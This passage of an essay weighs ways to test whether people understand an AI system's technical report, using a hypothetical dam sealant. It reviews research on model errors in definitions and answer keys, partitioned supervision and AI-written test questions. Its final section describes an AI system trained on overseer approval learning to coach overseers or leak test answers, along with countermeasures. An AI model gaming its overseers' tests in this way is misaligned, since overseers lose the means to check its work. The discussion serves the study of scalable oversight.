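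The researchers had seven models define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then use them. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. But models that had defined a concept correctly still misclassified about 28% of examples, where guessing would get 50% wrong. They also failed about 40% of the tasks that involved producing or editing an example. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then wrote a line that didn't rhyme.

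Some models also rejected their own correct answers. One version of Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, and correctly answered that they were third cousins. When the researchers gave the answer back to the model to mark, it rejected it. A model that did this while marking the official's test could fail someone for a correct answer.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with current ones. Today's best models would probably make far fewer errors, at least on textbook concepts. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on the physics inventory from Trento before the questions appeared online. Models may still be weak at judging definitions. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that models noticed when a term was in the wrong context, but often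 missed gaps in incomplete definitions and rejected some correct ones.

Writing a key also takes more than judging answers one by one, because the key has to include every answer that deserves a mark. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models lists of 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged each word separately or listed all the words that fitted the rule. The scores below are lower when a model misses words or wrongly includes them, and a perfect score is 1.

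| | Judging each word | Listing all the right words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, reasoning off | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning on | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning off | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning on | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Reasoning nearly closed the gap here because the models could apply the rule word by word. It helped less when they wrote tests for computer programs from prose descriptions. On the same kind of scale, Opus's tests improved from 0.65 to 0.86, still short of the 0.96 it scored when judging programs directly. GPT-5.1's tests did not improve. An answer key about the gel would be more like the program tests, since no simple rule generates the answers.

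A correct answer missing from the key is harder for a reviewer to catch than a wrong entry, because the reviewer has to think of it. When GPT-5.1 reviewed keys for the word lists, it found 64% of the words the researchers had removed. But it also proposed additions to 54% of the keys that had nothing missing, so much of its apparent success came from adding words freely. Suppose the council asks what could make the seal fail, and the key lists only heat and acid. An official who correctly answers "repeated freezing" gets no marks, even though they may understand the gel better than the people who pass.

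The program tests also suggest a way to divide the work. The models were good at choosing inputs to try but bad at working out what a correct program would return. When the researchers replaced the wrong outputs with outputs from a program known to be correct, the usable share of one model's test sets rose from 21% to 69%. The repaired sets still caught about 95% of wrong programs. An AI system could similarly propose good questions about the gel, as long as the answers came from elsewhere.

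### Answers from outside the system

An engineer can compute some answers for the council without consulting the AI system. The rate at which water seeps through a layer is proportional to the difference in water level across it divided by its thickness. If the thickness doubles and the difference in level rises by 50%, the flow is 1.5 ÷ 2, or 75% of what it was. But this calculation assumes that the gel stays intact, so it can't show whether the gel will crumble after twenty winters. A formal proof has the same limitation, since Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions but not that the assumptions are true of the gel.

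The tester can also take the answers from a solved case and keep them from the reader. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses AI systems that do research on making AI safe. It suggests testing ways to supervise this work on research projects that people finished after the AI's training data ends. The council could find a similar gel that failed elsewhere, hide the investigators' conclusions, and ask the official what went wrong. A new field may have few such cases, and because they are the ones people managed to solve, they may leave out whatever makes the others hard.

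The council can also check the official's predictions against what happens. The official could predict how much water will seep through when the reservoir is a quarter full, and a gauge would show whether the prediction was right. Nobody needs to understand the gel to read the gauge, although one good prediction may be luck. A bigger problem is that the council gets the result only after it has built the dam, and a first month without leaks is little evidence of how the dam will perform in its twentieth winter. Bowkis and colleagues argue that for the most powerful AI systems, waiting to see whether something goes wrong could itself be catastrophic.

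Finally, the tester can use a simpler version of the problem. If the chemists understand everything about the gel in a garden pond, where the pressure is low and the temperature at the bottom hardly changes, they can write and mark questions about the pond. But the council wants to know about the dam, and it would need answers about the dam to find out whether people who understand the pond also understand the dam. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same difficulty with training an AI on tasks people can check and hoping it will do well on those they can't.

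### Specialists who can each rule something out

Perhaps nobody can say why a trial seal failed, but a chemist can rule out salt as the cause and a geologist can rule out the rock. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) worked out how to use this partial knowledge to measure an AI system's accuracy.

Each question has K options, and each option belongs to one specialist's field. For each question, the tester picks a specialist at random and asks only whether the answer is theirs. A yes gives the right answer, and a no rules out one option. A test-taker who knows the right answer never chooses the option that has been ruled out. One who chooses a wrong answer hits that option, on average, once in K − 1 times. So if q is the share of these questions on which the test-taker avoids the ruled-out option, the estimated accuracy A is

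A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, someone who avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

Yin and colleagues tried this on AI models with several standard tests. Their estimates were generally close to the true accuracy, especially when they added some questions with known answers. But they derived the specialists' judgements from the known answers, so the experiments don't show how often real specialists would be wrong or unsure.

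The method is also much too imprecise for testing one official with eight questions. For someone who knows 70% of the answers, the standard error would be about 32 percentage points, compared with 16 if the tester had the full key. Someone who chose the ruled-out option on three of the eight questions would get an estimated accuracy of −12.5%. The tester would need nearly four times as many questions to get the same precision as with a full key. This is more practical for an AI system, which can answer hundreds of questions in a few minutes.

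The tester must also choose the specialists at random. If the tester always asked about the silliest option, almost everyone would avoid it and seem to know everything. The right answer also has to be on the list. If the tester asks all four specialists about a failed seal and they all say no, the cause is probably something outside their fields. The council would have learned something important about the gel but would still have no answer key.

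### When the experts disagree

Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One is deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed AI model reveals about a much more powerful one. Another is combining evidence. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million, but if they all rely on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as high as 20%. Experts may disagree about how much the papers have in common, and may have no way to settle the disagreement.

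Many experts would fail if the answer key took the majority's view on such questions. Suppose experts split 60 to 40 on three of the official's eight questions, and the pass mark is seven. An expert who gets the other five right must agree with the majority on at least two of the three to pass. If experts' views on the three are independent, about 35% of them would fail.

The majority can also be wrong. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, most physicists in the 19th century thought that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether. If these physicists had set an exam in 1880, a student who doubted the ether would have lost marks.

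The tester could instead ask what the disagreement depends on. Some chemists may expect the gel to last because it survived an artificial ageing test, while others don't trust that test. The official could explain what each side expects to find after five winters, and each side could mark the official's account of its view. This would show whether the official understands the dispute, though not which side is right.

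### AI-written questions and simulated pupils

Even with a sound answer key, a test needs wrong options that attract people who have misunderstood. Its questions also need high discrimination, meaning that they separate strong students from weak ones. The evidence on AI-written questions is mixed. In *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*, 159 medical students answered both AI-written and human-written questions. Average discrimination was 0.19 for the AI's questions and 0.29 for the human-written ones, and 56% of the AI's questions fell below the acceptable minimum of 0.20, compared with 26% of the human-written ones. *Human Expertise Outperforms Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education Assessments* found a smaller gap, with averages of 0.28 for AI and 0.34 for human experts. The experts' wrong options also worked better.

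Other comparisons found little difference. In *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology*, 15 questions written by AI and 14 written by teachers were about equally bad at separating stronger from weaker students, with discrimination scores of 0.08 and 0.09. *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* found that the AI's questions were easier but did not discriminate significantly worse. In *From Model to Classroom* (2025), students answering questions in Portuguese chose human-written distractors more often, but the differences in difficulty and discrimination were small and could be due to chance.

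Current models probably write better questions than the ones in these studies, since the paediatric questions date from March 2024. But all these studies concern subjects that people have taught for years. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) suggests that models recognise common student errors from educational material without understanding why other errors are rare. There is no such material about the gel. Using several models may not add much variety, because *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that different models' wrong options resembled one another but generally not those written by people.

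Researchers have also tried to cut the cost of trialling questions by using AI models in place of real pupils. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models play classes of American pupils with different abilities and answer 631 questions from the national mathematics tests. The share of simulated pupils who answered each question correctly correlated quite well with the real share, at up to 0.82 for the oldest pupils. Models that were weaker at mathematics simulated pupils better, apparently because the stronger ones struggled to make realistic mistakes.

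Simulated pupils are worse at showing which questions separate strong students from weak ones. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 42 models with real results on 793 reading questions. The best correlation was 0.231, and it came mainly from differences between the models, not from telling them to act as weaker or stronger students. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) also found that the models' responses matched students' responses too weakly to be used for evaluating single questions. In one example, a model gave almost no probability to a wrong option that many students had chosen.

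So simulated pupils can give a rough idea of how hard a question is, but they seem to predict poorly which wrong options people will choose. The council has little need of them, because almost everyone is new to the gel and it can easily find six real people to read the report and try the questions. Finding someone who can mark their answers is much harder.

### When the AI prepares people for the test

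An AI system that has written or seen the official's test can spoil it, just as leaked questions can spoil a concept inventory. This can happen without any intention to cheat. If developers reward a system whenever overseers pass, training will favour explanations that raise the pass rate, and the easiest way to raise it is to include the answers. Bowkis and colleagues expect a similar problem when people train research systems on human approval, because the remaining errors would be concentrated where reviewers are least likely to notice them.

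The obvious remedy is for someone else to write the test after the report is final and keep the test from the system. A second AI system would be cheap, but it may share some of the first one's mistakes. If each gets 10% of the answers wrong, both are wrong on only 1% of questions when their errors are independent, but on 5% when they share half their errors. Comparing their answers may not reveal these shared errors. The chemists could write questions about the parts of the report they can follow, but the other parts would remain untested.

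The system may still be able to predict the questions even if the tester keeps them secret. There may be only twenty changes to the dam worth asking about, and a thorough report would discuss them all. That improves the report but turns the test into one of recall. The tester can combine two changes, such as salt water and a thinner layer, which gives 190 possible pairs, but someone still has to know the answers.

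To check for coaching, the tester can write 16 questions and show the system a random eight before it writes the report. An official who gets seven of those right but only three of the eight hidden ones may have been coached. With one official this could easily be chance, but the same gap among twenty officials, each with a different random split, would be hard to explain without coaching. The split should be random because new versions of a question can differ in difficulty. *Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI* (2026) describes making consistent variants as a major challenge for automatic question writing.

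Follow-up questions help too, as they do with rehearsed answers in an oral audit. If the official says that the seal depends on strands clinging together, and then says that heat pulls the strands apart but would do no harm, an interviewer who knows nothing about gels can notice the contradiction. But consistent answers can still be wrong. In Mancoridis and colleagues' study, the model DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself about its own examples only about 2% of the time, yet it failed about half of the editing tasks. An official who has learned the AI system's mistake about salt will also give consistent answers, however long the interview lasts, so the council would learn more by putting some of the gel in a tank of salt water.
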